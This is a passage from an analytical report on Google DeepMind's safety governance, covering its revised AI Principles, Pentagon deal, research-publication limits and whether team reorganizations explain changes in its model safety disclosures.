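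The index mostly measures what companies disclose, so a company that published many weak tests might score better than one that tested carefully and published little. The letter grades also depend on a small panel's judgement, and the institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, is not neutral about AI companies. Still, the underlying comparisons are specific enough for Google to correct if they are wrong. Both sets of grades came out before the transfer to Global Affairs, so they can't show its effects.

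### The revised AI Principles

On 4 February 2025, Google removed from its AI Principles the list of applications it had promised not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. According to Nolan, this angered many engineers, and a union drive that DeepMind staff in London began in May 2026 had its origins in the decision.

Demis Hassabis and James Manyika defended the revision on Google's blog, arguing that democracies should lead in AI development at a time of global competition. They also said that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles still commit Google to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A year later, Google wrote that the update reflected its latest understanding of the opportunities and risks.

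Google published version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework on the same day, according to Google DeepMind's listed dates. It was therefore adding detail to its rules on model capabilities while dropping promises about how customers may use its models. The framework would not stop a government from choosing military targets with a model that had passed every test.

Google's Pentagon deal of April 2026 allowed any lawful government use of Gemini on classified networks. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to reconsider. Under the old principles, an internal reviewer could at least have cited a written ban on weapons. Nolan reported that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar deals, while Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military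 to stop using its products. Google therefore had a strong commercial reason to agree, regardless of which part of the company its reviewers worked in.

Google revised the principles 13 months after it split up RESIN. A larger RESIN might have argued harder against the change, but it probably could not have prevented it, because RESIN's job was to apply the principles and senior executives decided their content.

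### Limits on publishing research

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff described a tougher approval process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some said the company was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look bad. A person close to the company said the rules saved researchers from spending time on papers the company would never approve, and that it still published hundreds a year.

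An embargo on commercial secrets doesn't necessarily do much harm to safety research. A reluctance to publish results that make Gemini look bad would do more harm, because finding faults in Gemini is a large part of a safety researcher's job. Google published some unflattering results that year, such as Shi and colleagues' tests of attacks on Gemini 2.5. But outsiders see only the papers that Google approved, so they can't tell from these whether it blocked others.

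The volume of safety research is also hard to judge, because Google chose which examples to list and gave no yearly totals. It listed many publications from 2025 on a wide range of topics, including a method for measuring how much AI helps at each stage of a cyberattack, a way to generate rules of behaviour for robots, and a study of what might happen when AI agents trade at great speed. In December, its researchers also considered how to keep AGI safe if it emerged from a network of many specialized agents.

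Tighter control of research also began well before the merger, with the reviewing role that Jeff Dean gave Google's lawyers in 2021.

### What the reorganizations can explain

The timing of the reorganizations poorly matches the changes in what Google released and disclosed. Google moved the Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind in April 2024 and the Gemini app team in October, and its clearest lapse came five months later. Its documents then improved between April and November 2025, though it made no major move of a safety team in that period. The earlier moves could still have contributed, because a reorganization can take a year to have its full effect, but other causes explain more.

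Competition is the best explanation for the lapse. OpenAI published the safety document for its Deep Research model weeks late and, according to Fortune, declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider that a frontier model. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. Neither company had been through Google's reorganizations, although OpenAI had broken up a safety team of its own in 2024. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown and safety standards were falling across the industry.

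New laws probably contributed to the recovery. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI began to apply in August 2025, and Google signed the accompanying code of practice, under which developers are expected to write a safety and security report on each of their most capable models. Google's Argon report has almost the same title. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, and the report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Google might have published the Argon report without these rules, but by October it had much less choice about whether to publish one.

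Delays may also have improved Google's documentation. Artificial Analysis found that Argon was Google's first model above its smaller Flash line in more than seven months, so staff had fewer big releases to document and more time to document each one. This can't explain the better documents for Gemini 3, which came out before the delays. The change in leadership explains even less, because nearly all the changes described here, good and bad, happened under Hassabis, before Koray Kavukcuoglu took over in August 2026.

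So far, Google's disclosure has neither improved since April 2024 nor worsened since September 2026. People who want safety teams beside the model builders would have predicted both changes. But their main claim is that this arrangement makes the models safer, which can be true even if a model card is late.

Supporters of a company-wide office could say the 2025 lapse was to be expected, because Google DeepMind approved its own models while trying to get them released. They would also expect Google to publish documents more regularly once the responsibility teams were together. The Argon report fits this prediction, but Google had also published the Gemini 3 documents while the AI Responsibility team was still in Google DeepMind.

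Critics who want independent review would have predicted that Google discloses most when someone it does not control can embarrass or fine it, and that prediction fits the record best. Google published the card a week after Fortune's story, named testers when lawmakers complained, and wrote longer reports as governments began to require them. Some of this could be coincidence, since Google had said before the story that a report was coming. The evidence also supports outside pressure in general more than any particular design for an internal audit team.

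### The transferred team since September

The transfer to Global Affairs should eventually provide a better test, because the people it moved do identifiable work. No public account has established whether the AI Responsibility team lost access to the Gemini developers' work, as some members had feared, or has had more trouble publishing.

The Argon report is the closest thing to evidence. It describes lengthy tests of an unreleased model for weapons risks, and Google published it about a month after the planned date of the transfer. If the same people still do this work, they probably did not lose all access to unreleased models, though they could have finished many of the tests before the move.

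Google's research on chatbot users will reveal more about its willingness to disclose than its research on weapons will. Governments and customers now expect results on weapons, so Google would have to explain their absence, but nobody outside the company would notice if it never published a study of psychological dependence on Gemini.
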